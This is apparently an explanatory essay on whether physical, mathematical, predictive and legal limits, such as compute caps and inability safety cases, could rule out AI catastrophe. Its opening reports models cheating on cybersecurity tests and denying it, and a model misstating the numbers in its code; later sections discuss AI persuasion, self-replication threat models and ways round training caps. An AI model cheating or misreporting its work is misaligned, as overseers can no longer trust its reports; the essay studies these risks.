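Recent tests of AI have produced many results that developers would have struggled to deduce in advance. In July the UK institute tested whether five leading models would cheat on a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five did, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). While looking into Fable 5.2's seemingly honest record, peralice found that the model had sometimes claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from those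 in its code, which had at first looked like a grading error. Williams and colleagues showed that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, although nobody had yet listed it as something to check for.

Failures in real use can also improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the failures into new evaluations. Changes that raised the model's scores on these evaluations also made it behave more safely when it returned to use. The incidents supplied realistic cases that the earlier tests had lacked, and OpenAI could learn from them because the damage was small enough for it to stop, investigate and try again.

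## Limits in principle on computation and prediction

Tests like OpenAI's apply to one system at a time, and only after someone has built it, but some limits hold for any system that anyone could build. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and mathematicians have proved that certain tasks require a minimum number of steps. Small measurement errors also spoil long-range forecasts, however powerful the forecaster is. If one of these limits made a catastrophe impossible, nobody would need to test for it.

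### The energy needed to erase a bit

A computer stores information as bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must give off heat. A memory cell that could have held either value ends up in one fixed state, so its entropy falls, and the second law of thermodynamics requires entropy elsewhere to rise by at least as much. The minimum energy is

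energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin) the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to derive a limit on arithmetic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result discards 8 bits, and the intermediate steps discard a few more. Assuming about 10 erasures per FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so they could become about 3 million times as efficient, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

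Landauer's principle rests on thermodynamics, which is as well tested as the conservation of energy behind the ignition calculation. The figure of 10 erasures per FLOP is less certain, because chips can work with numbers shorter than 8 bits. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in theory avoid erasing bits and so exceed the limit.

Even without reversible computing, Landauer's limit leaves room for large gains in energy efficiency. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, takes 2.8 million kilowatt-hours. At Landauer's limit, it would take 0.9 kilowatt-hours.

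### How much room is left

More efficient chips are only one way to increase effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms and data. Forethought estimated how far each kind of improvement could go:

| Improvement | Possible increase in effective compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | 10^6 | 10^18 |
| More chips, powered by energy captured on Earth | 10^5 | 10^23 |
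| More chips, powered by the Sun's entire output | a further 10^9 | 10^32 |

The third row starts from AI chips' share of the world's electricity use, which was 0.1–0.3%. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times, which together give a factor of about 300,000.

The software figure has much weaker support. It is based on an assumed 10^29 FLOP to train GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. That is about 5 orders of magnitude more than a rough estimate for a human lifetime of learning. A further 4 to 10 orders come from guesses about the improvement over the brain that better data and algorithms could bring. The total is 9 to 15 orders, and the table gives the midpoint.

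Forethought calls its work a "rough research note" and warns that the limits for software and chip technology might be higher than it suggests. It also says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches those limits. Both warnings are reasonable. A slowdown would not invalidate the limits, but the possibility that they are higher means that Forethought's figures are only estimates.

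Even if 10^23 were a proven bound, it would exclude the infinite growth that appears in simplified models of AI improving itself, but not a catastrophe, because nobody has shown that a catastrophe needs more than 10^23 times today's effective compute. Companies could not rule out that models released in 2025, which are at the bottom of the range this bound allows, would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

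Physical limits are useful when the minimum energy a task requires is known. There are about 10^77 possible 256-bit encryption keys. If testing each key required erasing only one bit, a room-temperature computer running at Landauer's limit on the Sun's entire output would take about 3 × 10^22 years to try them all, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. Irreversible computers will therefore never break such a code by trying all the keys. But an attacker can steal the key or find a mistake in the encryption software, and Landauer's principle does not rule out either.

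### Two lower bounds from November 2026

Mathematicians can also prove that a task needs at least a certain number of steps on any machine. In November 2026, AI systems proved two lower bounds that people had been trying to prove for decades.

Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices combines a row of one with a column of the other, which takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications.

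According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. His method also works on larger n-by-n matrices, by repeatedly dividing them into quarters. Doubling n then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight, so the total grows as n^2.81.

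By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371. The exponent cannot go below 2, because any method has to produce n² entries, and many experts expected the true value to be exactly 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof starts by supposing a faster method exists. That method could be used repeatedly to shrink the networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than another theorem allows.

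The paper also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 1,000, that minimum is about 2.8 million, while the ordinary method uses a billion.

The second result, known as VP ≠ VNP, compares two numbers that can be calculated from a matrix. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Its determinant adds and subtracts products of three entries, taking one entry from each row and each column:

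(1×5×9) + (2×6×7) + (3×4×8) − (3×5×7) − (2×4×9) − (1×6×8) = 0

The permanent is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus, which gives 450. Each sum has 6 terms for a 3-by-3 matrix and more than 10^18 for a 20-by-20 one. There are shortcuts for computing the determinant of an n-by-n matrix in a polynomial number of steps, meaning no more than some fixed power of n.

Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent has no such shortcut using additions and multiplications alone. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the bound in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For some constant c and large enough n, the number of steps is at least

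2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

The exponent of n on the right keeps growing, so the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, but the exponent grows very slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound would be about n^2.2 for a matrix with a thousand rows. It would reach n^10 only for a matrix with 2^1000 rows, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

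### Ways around a lower bound

Both theorems concern exact answers. A program can estimate the product of two matrices by sampling k columns from one and the matching k rows from the other. The work grows as k × n², which for a fixed k is below the n^(9/4) minimum once n is large. The error, relative to the overall magnitude of the two matrices, shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Neural networks can tolerate some error of this kind, and developers already run them on numbers rounded to 8 bits.

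Similarly, in 2001 Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda found a randomised method that estimates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to within any chosen percentage, in a polynomial number of steps. A program could use this method to estimate the 450 in Gil's example to within 1%, even if VP ≠ VNP.

A lower bound also holds only for the operations it covers. Real computers can manipulate individual bits as well as add and multiply, and Fortnow points out that the theorem does not rule out a fast method that uses bit manipulation. Similarly, a proved limit on one technique does not apply to others. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems checked in August 2026, records a proof that broad versions of the standard technique could not bring the exponent below about 2.308. Within weeks, OpenAI got below that figure with a different technique.

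Some well-known lower bounds on computing time were only conjectures. One was the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It held that the time needed by any method grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. Researchers derived many other lower bounds from it. In October OpenAI found a method whose running time grows more slowly, disproving the hypothesis, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The bounds derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but it no longer supports them.

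The new method does not help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The programs people use for real 3-SAT problems rely on other methods, which have no comparable guarantee but often work well.

Fortnow makes the same point about P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture of this kind. If it is true, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick general method for finding them. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he writes that it could be true while existing solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he asked what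 P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they could not already do by other means.

To rule out a catastrophe this way, mathematicians would need an exact definition of a task that every route to the catastrophe requires, and a proof that no feasible system can perform that task even approximately. Deceiving a supervisor, for example, has no exact definition. Mathematicians are a long way from such a proof even for tasks that are easy to define, such as Fortnow's example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. Proving that this is hard would mean showing that every efficient method fails at it, including neural networks with any possible set of weights.

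### Why long forecasts fail

Limits on prediction look more promising, because a plan to cause harm seems to require knowing what will happen next. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so forecasts eventually fail even if the system follows exact rules.

One simple rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the whole-number part. Applied repeatedly to 0.314159…, it gives 0.14159…, 0.4159…, 0.159… and so on. Someone who knows only the first six decimal places of the starting number can tell that the value after five steps begins 0.9, but knows nothing about the value after six. Each step multiplies the error by ten, so forecasting one step further requires measuring the starting number ten times as precisely.

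In general, an error that starts at δ grows to about δ × e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, it lasts for

t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose a temperature forecast starts from a measurement accurate to 0.01 degrees, and its error doubles every day. If an error above 5 degrees makes the forecast useless, the forecast is useful for about 9 days, the time the error takes to grow 500-fold. Measuring a million times more precisely adds only about 20 days. Improving precision by a factor of 10^23, as large as Forethought's total for effective compute on Earth, would add about 76 days.

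This limit is much tighter than Landauer's. No amount of intelligence would let a system forecast such temperatures a year ahead from measurements of realistic precision. Averages can still be predictable, such as July being warmer than January in London. The ignition calculation worked for a similar reason, because the physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost without predicting the path of a single nucleus.

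### Steering instead of forecasting

An agent that wants a particular outcome can often do without a long forecast, because it can watch what happens and correct it. Suppose an agent can measure the number in the example to within 0.0001 and adjust it slightly before each step, and it wants to keep the number near 0.111…, which the rule leaves unchanged. After a correction, the number is within 0.0001 of the target. The next step increases the error to at most 0.001, and the agent corrects it again. The agent can repeat this indefinitely without ever needing an adjustment much larger than 0.001, even though its forecasts would fail after about four steps if it made no corrections.

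In 1990, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke described a method for controlling chaotic physical systems with small pushes. It works because these systems magnify small pushes as well as small errors. People do something similar when they balance a broom on one hand. They can keep it upright for a minute, though few could predict which way it will lean in ten seconds.

An agent can also make its surroundings simpler. A farmer who cannot forecast next month's rain can build a greenhouse and water the plants from a tank, so the rain matters much less. Factories and computer networks are predictable largely because people designed them to be, so an agent working inside them faces less chaos than one trying to forecast the weather.

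The limit on prediction still restricts some plans in chaotic systems, where a plan would probably fail if it depended on a single action having a precise effect years later, with no chance to correct it. Steering such a system requires observing it often and acting before errors grow too large. These repeated corrections give people more opportunities to notice the plan, but that helps only if someone is watching. It also doesn't help with harms that need little prediction once they have begun, such as the release of a contagious virus.

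### A claimed ceiling on forecasting and persuasion

Some researchers expect practical limits well below those set by physics or mathematics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, and should not be treated as a potential superintelligence. They think that in some areas skilled people are already close to the best possible performance, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable randomness.

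They named two such areas in a passage quoted on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged text messages with an AI or a human without being told which. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did.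 AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

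These results refute the broad claim that AI cannot beat trained people at persuasion, but they don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim. Changing an opinion about policy is not an action, and it need not be against anyone's interest. Donating is an action, but it cost at most £1, and many donors presumably thought the money well spent. The experiments also did not test teams with simple tools, because the human persuaders worked alone and could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

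Such tools might matter, because AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. The AI averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

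The effects also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading matters for elections, but less for any catastrophe that requires persuading someone only once, for instance to hand over a password.

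The evidence on forecasting is less systematic. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports on people whose AI forecasters make money on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. One person's system had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest, by about 25%, and the stock market by a similar margin. A market price combines the judgements of many people, some with good tools, so beating it on elections would be strong evidence against the prediction. But a trader can also profit by reacting quickly to news or by betting on sport, and people whose systems lose money have less reason to talk about them. A direct test would give AI and teams of trained forecasters the same geopolitical questions at the same time.

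*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. This may well be right about forecasting, but it is too strong for persuasion against self-interest, which Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not test at serious stakes.

Even if both predictions held, they would do little to rule out a catastrophe. Fraudsters already persuade people to hand over their savings, and each can hold only a few conversations at once. An AI system no more persuasive than a skilled fraudster could hold millions of conversations at once, and only a few would need to succeed.

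## Caps on training compute

Physical limits on computing lie far above anything AI developers do today, but governments could set a much lower limit by law. The usual proposal is to cap the training compute of any single model. The argument that this would prevent a catastrophe has two premises:

1. Training a model with a dangerous capability takes at least C FLOP.
2. No training run exceeds a cap, K, which is lower than C.

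If both are true, nobody trains a dangerous model. The ratio C/K is then a genuine safety margin, like the physicists' safety factor.

Governments have a reasonable chance of enforcing a cap on training compute. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the argument that compute can be regulated because officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it. In practice, regulators still rely on the figures that developers report.

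The harder problem is estimating C, the minimum training compute needed to produce a dangerous model. Such a minimum plausibly exists, since more compute generally makes models more capable, and models trained with 10^22 FLOP have looked harmless so far. But experience with models can only put an upper bound on C. If someone trains a dangerous model with 10^26 FLOP, C is at most 10^26. A thousand harmless models trained with 10^22 FLOP don't show that C is higher than 10^22, because a better method might produce a dangerous model with the same compute. Physicists could use the size of a nitrogen nucleus to set a cautious value for their calculation, but nobody has a similar basis for a lower bound on C.

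The cap, C, also depends on which catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Helping a novice make a known virus probably takes a less capable model than outwitting every government, so a cap that prevents superintelligence might not reduce the risk from biological weapons.

### A proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP

The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It could last for decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. Its main limits use the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing speed:

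| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Running a cluster faster than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

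Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could therefore do some training that ought to be monitored, but would struggle to complete a banned run.

Scher and colleagues admit that "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they expected models below it to be safe with 2025 methods, with some room for those methods to improve. The limit is about a hundredth of what the largest training runs used that year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

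By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty would let people keep using them. If one of those models is already dangerous, the treaty gives no protection against it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why such a model would be much harder to contain than to prevent. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, and no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A cap may have come too late for biological weapons, because companies could not rule out a danger from their 2025 models.

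### Thresholds in current law

Existing laws don't cap training compute but use it to decide which models face extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

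California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

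Neither California's law nor Europe's caps training compute. A company may train a model with 10^27 FLOP in either place if it meets the duties this triggers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions critics who worry that companies will stay just below the Californian threshold. That would comply with a cap, but under this law it would let a company avoid the duties with a model almost as capable as one that triggers them.

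The European figure dates from 2023. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the EU's 2026 amendments to the act postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, among other changes. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to revise the state's definitions, including that of a frontier model.

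Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to reduce the burden on local firms. Raising it makes sense for a law aimed at the most advanced models, since ordinary models use more compute every year. But a cap meant to stay below C has to fall, because better methods keep lowering C. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for large developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It acknowledged that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and said that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense.

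### How quickly a cap expires

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. If C starts at C₀, then after t years it is

C = C₀ / g^t

The cap stops working when C falls to K, which happens after

t = log(C₀/K) / log(g)

A cap a thousand times below C₀ lasts about 6.3 years if g is 3. It lasts 3 years if g is 10, and 1.7 years if g is 60.

Barnett cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. Anson Ho, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The same cap would last ten years if g is 2 and less than two years if g is 50.

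The estimates come from records of past models. One method is to find models that reached a given level of ability and measure how fast the compute used to train them has fallen. Developers often keep training compute secret, and models soon score too high for the tests to tell them apart, so each trend relies on a handful of data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. That figure is implausible, but the same method also produces more believable estimates.

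Other researchers, including Ho in an earlier paper, fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho's paper assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. A critic argued that this assumption is false and that the true rate of progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner, because companies publish little about how much compute post-training takes.

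A cap might stay effective for longer than these rates suggest, because some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs. In experiments that Ho describes, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, used 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress may come from using a few good methods at larger scales, which a cap would prevent. But Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

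To see roughly what this means for MIRI's limit, suppose that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2025 could give dangerous help with biological weapons. Training a model with the same ability would take only about 10^24 FLOP by 2027 if g is 10, or by 2029 if g is 3.

Regulators could lower the cap each year, but they would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. If g is 10, meaning the compute needed falls tenfold each year, work that needs 16 H100s today would need fewer than two after a year and about a sixth of one after two years. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary home computers to become dangerous eventually, and doubt that anyone could monitor them or that it would be right to try.

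### A human lifetime of learning

MIRI's limit happens to match one estimate of the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Figures in Forethought's work on physical limits imply about 10^24 FLOP, which a brain performing 10^15 operations a second would reach in roughly 30 years.

If the estimate is right, people reach human ability with 10^24 FLOP of learning. No law of nature would then require C to be above 10^24 for a system as capable as a person, and better training methods could in principle bring such a system under the cap. Scher and colleagues similarly take the fact that AI models need far more data than people do as a sign that much more efficient methods are possible.

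The estimate that a human brain learns with about 10^24 FLOP doesn't imply that anyone is close to finding an equally efficient algorithm. The estimate leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with. Brains also don't work in floating-point arithmetic, so the conversion to FLOP could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction. Human ability isn't the point where danger starts, either. One ordinary person can rarely cause a catastrophe, but a company could run thousands of copies of an equally able program. A more efficient learner than the brain might also need less than 10^24 FLOP.

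### Ways around a training cap

A model can also become more capable after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and they tend to do better when given more time. An estimate in Ho's list for Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests as equivalent to roughly ten times more training compute. That would reduce a thousandfold safety margin to a hundredfold one, even if no training run broke the cap. Barnett points out that very long reasoning may need so many chips that it is practical only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. The inspectors would then have to check what models are working on, as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

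Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could distill a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and stay under MIRI's limit. Distillation can spread the teacher's abilities, but it doesn't by itself produce abilities beyond them. It therefore undermines a cap most when the cap takes effect after developers have trained powerful models.

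Under current law, a company might train a teacher model above the compute threshold, keep it private and sell a student model that falls below the threshold. Ansari describes this as a known loophole. The loophole may be narrower in Europe than it looks. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that the AI Act can cover models they never release.

A developer could also split one large run among many small clusters. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred such clusters working together with no loss of speed would need about a week. MIRI's treaty would count them as one cluster and ban the arrangement, but it would be hard to detect. Clusters used to need fast, constant connections to train a model together, and newer methods need much less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, whose scattered machines synchronised only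 once every 38 minutes, and start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It is still unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the largest runs in single data centres.

The number of chips can also keep growing under a cap on training runs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development, assumes that installed compute keeps increasing, so a laboratory reaches each later level of ability with more compute than it would have had without the pause. A country that left the treaty after several years could start a much larger run than anyone could have managed when it joined.

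### How much research a cap would stop

Better training methods make a compute cap less effective, but the cap might slow their discovery, because researchers need compute to find them. To test this idea on past innovations, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one.

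Training the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is 250 times less than the level at which MIRI's treaty would start monitoring. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute, though some of them needed many chips for a short time. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of the innovations, and so would limiting them to eight H100s.

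These figures leave out failed experiments and later checks at larger scale, so the discoveries took more compute than the papers report. But researchers under a cap would have tried to use less, so the figures may also overstate how much the discoveries required. The count gives every innovation equal weight, although by one estimate the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of average progress. A cap could have more effect in future, since the compute used in such experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, half of the innovations that need a significant amount of compute will take more than 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

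MIRI's treaty therefore also restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered clusters, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and whistleblowers. Those controls would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

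### Whether fixed compute would stop AI from improving itself

Suppose AI systems take over AI research while the stock of chips stays the same. They might improve their own software faster and faster, or they might run short of chips for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the second possibility with a formula that economists use for production. If compute and research labour matter equally, it is

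pace = [½ × H^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here H is compute, L is research labour, and both start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with fixed compute, unlimited labour can raise the pace to at most (½)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is −0.2, no number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress more than 32 times faster, a ceiling that Forethought rounds to 30. A thousand times more labour would make progress about ten times faster. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. Critics of the idea of runaway progress have used a figure of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, and it gives a ceiling of about 6.

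Forethought doubts that these values apply to AI research. The economic studies typically covered changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Over longer periods, industries find new ways to use plentiful labour, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero, the value at which there is no ceiling.

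Forethought's most important objection is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and fixed compute allows only a fixed number of those. But over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so researchers could run fewer of these experiments, yet software progress did not slow down.

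Forethought still thinks a bottleneck could appear after software has improved by several orders of magnitude. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho considers compute a stronger bottleneck, because some methods bring large gains only in large runs. He puts the chance of such rapid software progress at around 15%.

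Even if the economists' formula is right, it limits the rate of software improvement but not the total. If software improves tenfold per year, a cap at a thousandth of C lasts three years. The cap would last 34 days if progress were 32 times as fast, and about six months if the speedup were limited to 6 times. Progress would probably slow as good ideas became harder to find, but the formula doesn't show that it would slow soon enough for the cap to hold.

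### Compute is easy to count

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024. In passages that Ansari quotes, she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons is that longer reasoning at run time can change how dangerous a model is without extra training.

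Supporters of a cap accept much of this. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned run, and an inspector can check the calculation before the run starts. An evaluation can't begin until there is a model to test, and by then someone may have copied or stolen it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. A cap blocks any run above the limit, including one whose dangers nobody foresaw.

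This is an advantage over testing, but it helps only to show that no run exceeds K. It provides no evidence about C, which is the subject of Hooker's objection. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators lower the cap when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. That would help regulators track how quickly C falls, but not determine where it started. The proposal also calls for "a substantial safety margin" because the tests are imprecise, but without a value for C, regulators can't calculate the margin that any cap provides.

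## Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A cap on training compute relies on an estimate of how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and nobody has a good estimate. Once a model exists, its developer can instead test whether the model can do what a catastrophe would require. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares this to explaining why a robber won't steal a diamond. One explanation is that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it.

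An inability argument claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where anybody can download the model and remove its safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would probably take this form, since companies had already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and could argue that a model was below all of them.

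### From a catastrophe to a test

Nobody can safely find out whether a model could help build a biological weapon by letting someone try. Clymer and colleagues therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe to run and easier than the dangerous activity. In outline, a developer has to do five things:

1. List the threat models, meaning the paths by which the model, or people using it, could cause a catastrophe.
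2. For each path, find a capability that it can't do without.
3. Choose a proxy task that any system with that capability could also do.
4. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task, using prompts, tools and further training.
5. Show that the model still fails, with enough room to spare for later improvements.

One threat model is an AI system that earns money online and copies itself to more machines until it has significant financial resources. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. A system that can't do this, even after being trained to, is very unlikely to support itself on the internet.

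The argument is that any system with the dangerous capability could do the proxy task, so a system that can't do the task lacks the capability. An easy proxy makes this conclusion safer, because a system that fails at something easy is probably far from having the dangerous capability. But if the model passes, the test doesn't show whether it has the capability. Of the millions of people who could open a Mechanical Turk account, hardly any could make a fortune with it. The developer then needs a harder proxy, but the harder the task, the more likely it is that a system could fail it and still be able to cause the catastrophe.

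### What breaks the argument

A developer can test only for the dangers it has listed. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, will inevitably miss some dangers. They ask developers to show only that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people and AI systems it stands in for. To show this, a developer must still work out who might want to cause a catastrophe, how determined they are and what resources they have. Clymer and colleagues also want outside experts to write a "risk case" against the system, so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial.

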